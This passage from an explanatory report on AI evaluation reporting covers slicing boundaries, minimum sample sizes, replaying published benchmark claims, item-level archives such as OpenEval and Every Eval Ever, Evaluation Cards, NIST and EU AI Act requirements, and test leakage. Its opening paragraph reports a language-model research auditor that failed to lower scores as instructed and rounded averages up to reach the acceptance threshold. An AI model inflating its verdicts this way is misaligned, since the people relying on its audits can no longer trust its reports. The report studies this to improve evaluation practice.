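Here the corrected rate is (2.88% − 2%)/(90% − 2%), or 1%. The correction works only if the reader's error rates are the same in the checked sample as in the rest of the data, so comparing two agents requires a checked sample from each.

A language model's overall verdict can also contradict its own findings. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) tested an automatic research auditor on 23 cases with planted faults. The auditor correctly called one kind of fault critical in 22 of the 23 cases, but did not lower the relevant score as far as its instructions required. In 17 cases, it also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. The paper recommends that language models list findings and that a fixed rule turn the list into a verdict.

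### Where the boundaries fall

Slices by context often have natural boundaries, but someone has to decide where to divide a range such as age, length or difficulty. Suppose a model answers 500 questions about documents of up to 20,000 words, spread evenly over all lengths. It is 60% accurate on documents of 8,000 to 12,000 words and 95% accurate on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 88%. Each row of the table shows the same 500 results divided differently.

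| Boundaries (words) | Accuracy in each slice, shortest first | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88%, 88% | Length makes no difference |
| 12,000 | 83%, 95% | The model is worse on short documents |
| 8,000 | 95%, 83% | The model is worse on long documents |
| 8,000 and 12,000 | 95%, 60%, 95% | The model is worse on medium-length documents |

All the percentages are correct, and the slices are large enough that chance is not the problem. The results depend on how the data is divided. Geographers encountered this when drawing districts on maps, and they call it the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Changing the number of districts can change the results (the scale effect), and so can moving the borders while keeping the number the same (the zoning effect). The first three rows show a zoning effect. Robinson's literacy figures show a scale effect, since the correlation was stronger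 across the nine divisions than across the states.

A developer can hide a weakness by picking the boundary at 10,000 words, and a critic can pick whichever boundary makes the model look worst. An evaluator can guard against both by fixing the boundaries beforehand for a reason unrelated to the results, such as doctors switching to adult doses at a certain age. Repeating the analysis with other boundaries and reporting whether the finding still holds also helps. If the results include each document's exact length, plotting accuracy against length avoids most of the problem, although the evaluator still has to choose how much to smooth the graph.

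### When to stop dividing

Dividing results into smaller groups leaves fewer cases in each, so organisations often set a minimum group size for reporting. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, publishes no average for a group with fewer than 62 pupils in the sample, according to Yavuz and Kaplan. They note that this mostly affects historically underrepresented groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required at least 100 cases for each combination of characteristics in US census data, and many combinations had too few to report.

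A fixed minimum number of cases is easy to apply, but the number needed depends on what the figure is for. With 62 questions and an accuracy near 90%, the margin of error is about 7 or 8 points, which is small enough to rule out an accuracy of 70% but far too large to tell 90% from 93%. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes instead that an evaluator keep testing a model on a task until the interval around its score is narrow enough. The same rule can be applied to slices. Dividing them further is worthwhile if the new slices could lead to different decisions and the evaluator has, or can collect, enough cases to tell them apart.

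An evaluator can also test whether scores differ between slices by more than chance would produce. If a model is 90% accurate everywhere, its scores on slices of 20 questions will have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points. When the observed spread is no larger than that, the estimate of A in the empirical Bayes formula is zero, and every slice gets the regression's prediction. The results then give no evidence that this division separates strong areas from weak ones. This test can miss a single bad slice among many, so the evaluator should collect more cases for any slice that concerns something dangerous, regardless of the spread.

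## Can outsiders check the summaries that are published?

Most of the checks in the previous section need item-level results, which people who want to check a claim usually don't have. In a 2023 *Science* article, *Rethink Reporting of Evaluation Results in AI*, Ryan Burnell and 15 colleagues called on researchers to break results down by the task features that affect performance, and to publish the result for every item so that others could make their own breakdowns.

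Since then, researchers have built public archives and a standard format for item-level results, but developers still often leave these results out. Singh audited 16 claims of "no loss of quality", and none came with item-level results for the tasks it covered.

### A census of past claims

Qin and Tong tried to find out how often the public record is good enough to rework a published result. They used one version of Inspect Evals, a large collection of ready-made tests started by the UK's AI Security Institute and two partners, and found 129 candidates. They left out AgentDojo, which they had already audited, and four tests that depended on files that could change without notice.

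For each of the remaining 124 tests, they looked for everything needed to recheck one past claim, such as "this model beat that one", including the models' answers or scores, the version of the scorer that produced the result, and how the evaluators treated failed runs and averaged the results. They found enough for 14 of the tests.

The table shows what was missing in 103 of the 110. (The other seven belong to a separate random sample of ten.) The table counts only the first gap Qin and Tong found in each test, so a test may have had others.

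| First gap | Tests |
|---|---|
| No way to tie the public files to the exact test and results behind the claim | 47 |
| No results for several models on the same items | 35 |
| No record of the verdicts of a language model that acted as judge | 9 |
| Other gaps, such as no stated rule for missing answers | 12 |

Anyone can still run most of these tests. But a new run produces new answers, and possibly new verdicts from the judge, so it can't show whether the published claim followed from the original results.

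The census covers one collection on one date, and Qin and Tong say it does not estimate how common the problem is elsewhere. They also stress that their being unable to replay a test does not make the test defective. They searched only the collection itself, the papers and official documentation, and the files these link to, so some of the missing records may exist in places they didn't look.

Outsiders can sometimes recalculate a published summary without item-level results. For BIG-Bench Extra Hard, Qin and Tong needed only the published scores on its 23 tasks and the number of questions in each. Every rounded score matched just one whole number of correct answers, which is the principle behind the GRIM test. These counts were enough to recalculate the overall averages, but not to check a claim about a subset of questions drawn from several tasks.

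Rechecking a published claim does not always confirm it. Qin and Tong could complete three of the ten tests in their random sample, and in all three the winner depended on the scoring rule. But in AgentDojo, only the order of the two losing models changed.

Qin and Tong propose that developers release, with each advertised claim, the smallest set of records needed to replay it. Nobody has tested this proposal yet, and Qin and Tong say they can't tell from their census how many of the 110 failures it would have prevented.

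### OpenEval: an archive of single answers

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, first published in April 2026, argues that evaluators should publish item-level results in a standard form whenever law and ethics allow. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

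Each entry holds the original question, the text the model received, the model's settings, its response and the score. Outsiders need both the question and the text the model received because evaluation programs word their instructions differently, as Epoch AI found with GPQA-Diamond.

Records like these let outsiders test whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Task 15 of bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles, is supposed to measure basic deduction. One puzzle says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers sorted the puzzles into three groups by which models tended to get them right. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another.

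A model's score on this task depends on both how well it reasons and which animal it tends to name. A reader could not have discovered this from the total scores or the puzzles without also seeing the models' answers.

The researchers also looked for questions that fail to separate strong models from weak ones. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores on it and their scores on the rest of the test. A good question has a clearly positive correlation. They examined 567 questions from MMLU, using 66 models from before November 2023. On 144 of the questions, fewer than a fifth of the models answered correctly, below the roughly one quarter expected from guessing among four options. The average correlation for those 144 was −0.02, so they did almost nothing to separate strong models from weak ones. Some may have wrong answer keys and others may have been too hard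 for models of that period, but someone would have to read the questions to find out which.

### Every Eval Ever: a common format

Results from different sources are hard to compare when each source records different things. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on MMLU in one report and 48.8 in another. The two scores came from different programs running the same test.

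Every Eval Ever is a standard format for recording an evaluation run. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested and how they accessed it, what settings they used, and what the score means, including whether a higher number is better. A second, optional file contains the prompt, response and score for every item. Software converts the logs of three popular evaluation programs into this format, and a validator checks each record before it enters a public repository. If two sources disagree, the repository keeps both records.

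Recording what a score means can matter as much as recording the settings. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, and researchers often use it to judge compressed models. The same predictions by Llama-2-7B on a standard text give a perplexity of 5.47 if we average its errors over *tokens* (the pieces of words that models process) and 8.79 if we average them over words. A reader who compared the per-token figure from one paper with the per-word figure from another could mistake the difference for damage from compression.

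The item-level file can also show why two totals differ. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three open models and compared the results, item by item, with those published by HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. On one reasoning test, HELM's log for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, each scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another test, the same instructions selected different questions in the rerun, so the two totals were not comparable.

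By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 results, but many records have large gaps. On average across the 31 kinds of source, only 23% of records give the model's temperature setting. The format accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would have excluded most existing results. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that the format's value depends on wide adoption and that developers may keep omitting important details.

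### Evaluation Cards: short takeaways with a trail behind them

Many people who use evaluation results will never open an item-level file. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists from nine organisations. Every policy interviewee said policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together the technical details. They also wanted to know who had reported a score and whether they could compare it with others.

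An Evaluation Card presents the same record in two views. The research view lists the missing settings. The default view describes the gap in plain language: "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." For each benchmark, it also gives what the test measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

A reader can trace a score through five levels: a family of related tests, a composite index if there is one, the benchmark, a subset of its questions, and the scoring rule. For example, a reader can trace the claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" to the model's accuracy on the advanced subset of a test called MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. The most detailed result available this way is the score for a subset, so anyone who wants to see individual answers still needs the item-level file, if there is one.

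This is a sensible response to the policy readers' request, since it gives them a short summary that stays connected to its evidence. Some interviewees praised the cards and said that they save time, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet tested them systematically with users, so it is unknown whether they lead readers to better conclusions.

They also used the cards to audit public reporting:

| What they examined | What they found |
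|---|---|
| 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule | 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test |
| 180 pairs of model and benchmark reported by both the developer and an outsider | Developers gave none of the basic settings, and outsiders gave 16.6% on average |
| 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark | Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% |
| 181 scores that several organisations had reported | 94 differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold |

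Organisations choose which results to repeat and often use different settings, so the last row does not mean that half of all published scores are unreliable. The audit describes only what reached the database, and a developer may have stated a setting in a paper that nobody copied into the record. Much of the data comes from Every Eval Ever, so the similar gaps the two projects report are not independent findings.

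Another of the audit's headline figures is easy to misread. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for, but they had a matching documentation card for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card score 93% for completeness and those without score 11%. If the rest of the collection is similar, the median is the score of a typical benchmark without a card, and it mostly reflects how many cards the project has collected so far.

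### What official texts ask for

American guidance on reporting is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The draft covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for the technical staff who carry out evaluations, but also sought comments from people who use the reports, such as buyers.

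The NIST draft focuses on models' capabilities, though NIST says many of its practices also apply to other kinds of behaviour. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to widen the scope in the final version, arguing that accuracy is a necessary but not sufficient aim for an evaluation. An international guide from July 2026, NAAIMES (2026), refers evaluators to the NIST draft for advice on testing agents. The guide does not cover the interpretation of results, so it gives no advice on how to get from a score to a claim.

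The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires some breakdowns of accuracy. Under Annex IV, the provider of a high-risk system, such as a program that screens job applicants, must include in its technical documentation the system's expected overall accuracy and its accuracy for the specific people or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The provider must also include test logs and signed, dated test reports.

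A provider that reported only overall accuracy would not meet this requirement. But Annex IV does not specify how finely to divide the groups. A provider might report separate figures by sex and by skin type but none for darker-skinned women, who fared worst in *Gender Shades*. Annex IV also does not list breakdowns by task difficulty or type.

The public can check little of the Annex IV documentation, because the provider has to show it to the authorities but doesn't have to publish it. Customers get somewhat more, since under Article 13 the instructions for use must describe the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate.

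These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Could published questions leak into training?

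The most common objection to releasing item-level results is that developers may train new models on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. High scores would then partly reflect memorisation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publication also helps developers recognise test questions and remove them from training data, and helps outsiders investigate suspicious scores. Publication does help in both ways, but developers decide whether to remove the questions, and they benefit from high scores.

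Evaluators can also keep some questions secret. Suppose an evaluator withholds 100 of 1,000 questions, chosen at random, and a later model scores 92% on the public questions and 76% on the secret ones. The two sets should be about equally hard, and a gap of 16 points is very unlikely to be chance, so the model was probably trained on the public questions or close copies. With only 100 secret questions, though, a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

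Some evaluators keep the whole test secret. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a service, announced in July 2026, in which NIST runs models on hidden data and gives the developers their results. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results because the first version includes few datasets. Scale AI took a similar approach with DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy argues that holding back the data lets people trust the results.

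Keeping a test secret prevents models from memorising it, but also prevents outsiders from checking it. Researchers found the flawed questions in GSM8K because they could read the test. If DualChem has similar flaws, only Scale and the people it gives access to can find them.

A compromise is to publish a row for every item with its number, its category and whether the model got it right, but without the question. For the medical test at the start, outsiders could use a thousand such rows to discover that the model gets half the dose questions wrong. They could also count flips between two versions of a model. They could not detect a wrong answer key or a badly chosen category from these rows.

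An evaluator might also wait a year and publish the questions and answers once a new test has replaced the old one. By then the developer may have replaced the model too, so they would come too late for someone who had to decide whether to use it.

### Private records, dangerous answers and the cost of the work

Some transcripts should never be published, for example because they contain details about patients or a model's instructions for making a weapon. Evaluators can share these only with researchers who prove their identity and accept conditions on use. But as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out, registering researchers does not remove the legal limits on sharing private or licensed data.

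The alternative is to let an outside body examine the model and publish its own findings. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that NIST's centre for AI testing had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with weaker safeguards so that it can see what the models can do. The centre is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate systems while keeping data confidential.

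Those numbers show that developers will give a government body access, but not that the public gets better information as a result. Some of the testing may be done in classified settings, in which case readers would get at most another summary by a different author.

Outside evaluators have added details that were missing from a developer's verdict. For instance, the UK's AI Security Institute showed how much GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets depended on the wording of its instructions.

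The best evidence that outside audits change behaviour is the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, which found that the companies audited in the original study had improved, while others still had high error rates for darker-skinned women. Those auditors could test products on the open market with their own photographs, but this method doesn't work for an unreleased model or for checking what a developer found in its own tests.

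The last objection to publishing the answers is the time it takes. Publishing them doesn't require running the model again, but someone has to convert the files, check them for errors and private material, and upload them. The converters built for OpenEval and Every Eval Ever reduce this work, and sharing results can save other researchers money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. An archive also needs people to correct mistakes and money for storage for years, and neither project has shown that it can secure them.

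The two archives show that the technical side is manageable. They are weaker evidence that developers will cooperate, because much of their material was already public in some form. OpenEval acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well hold-outs, restricted access and delayed release work as safeguards in practice.
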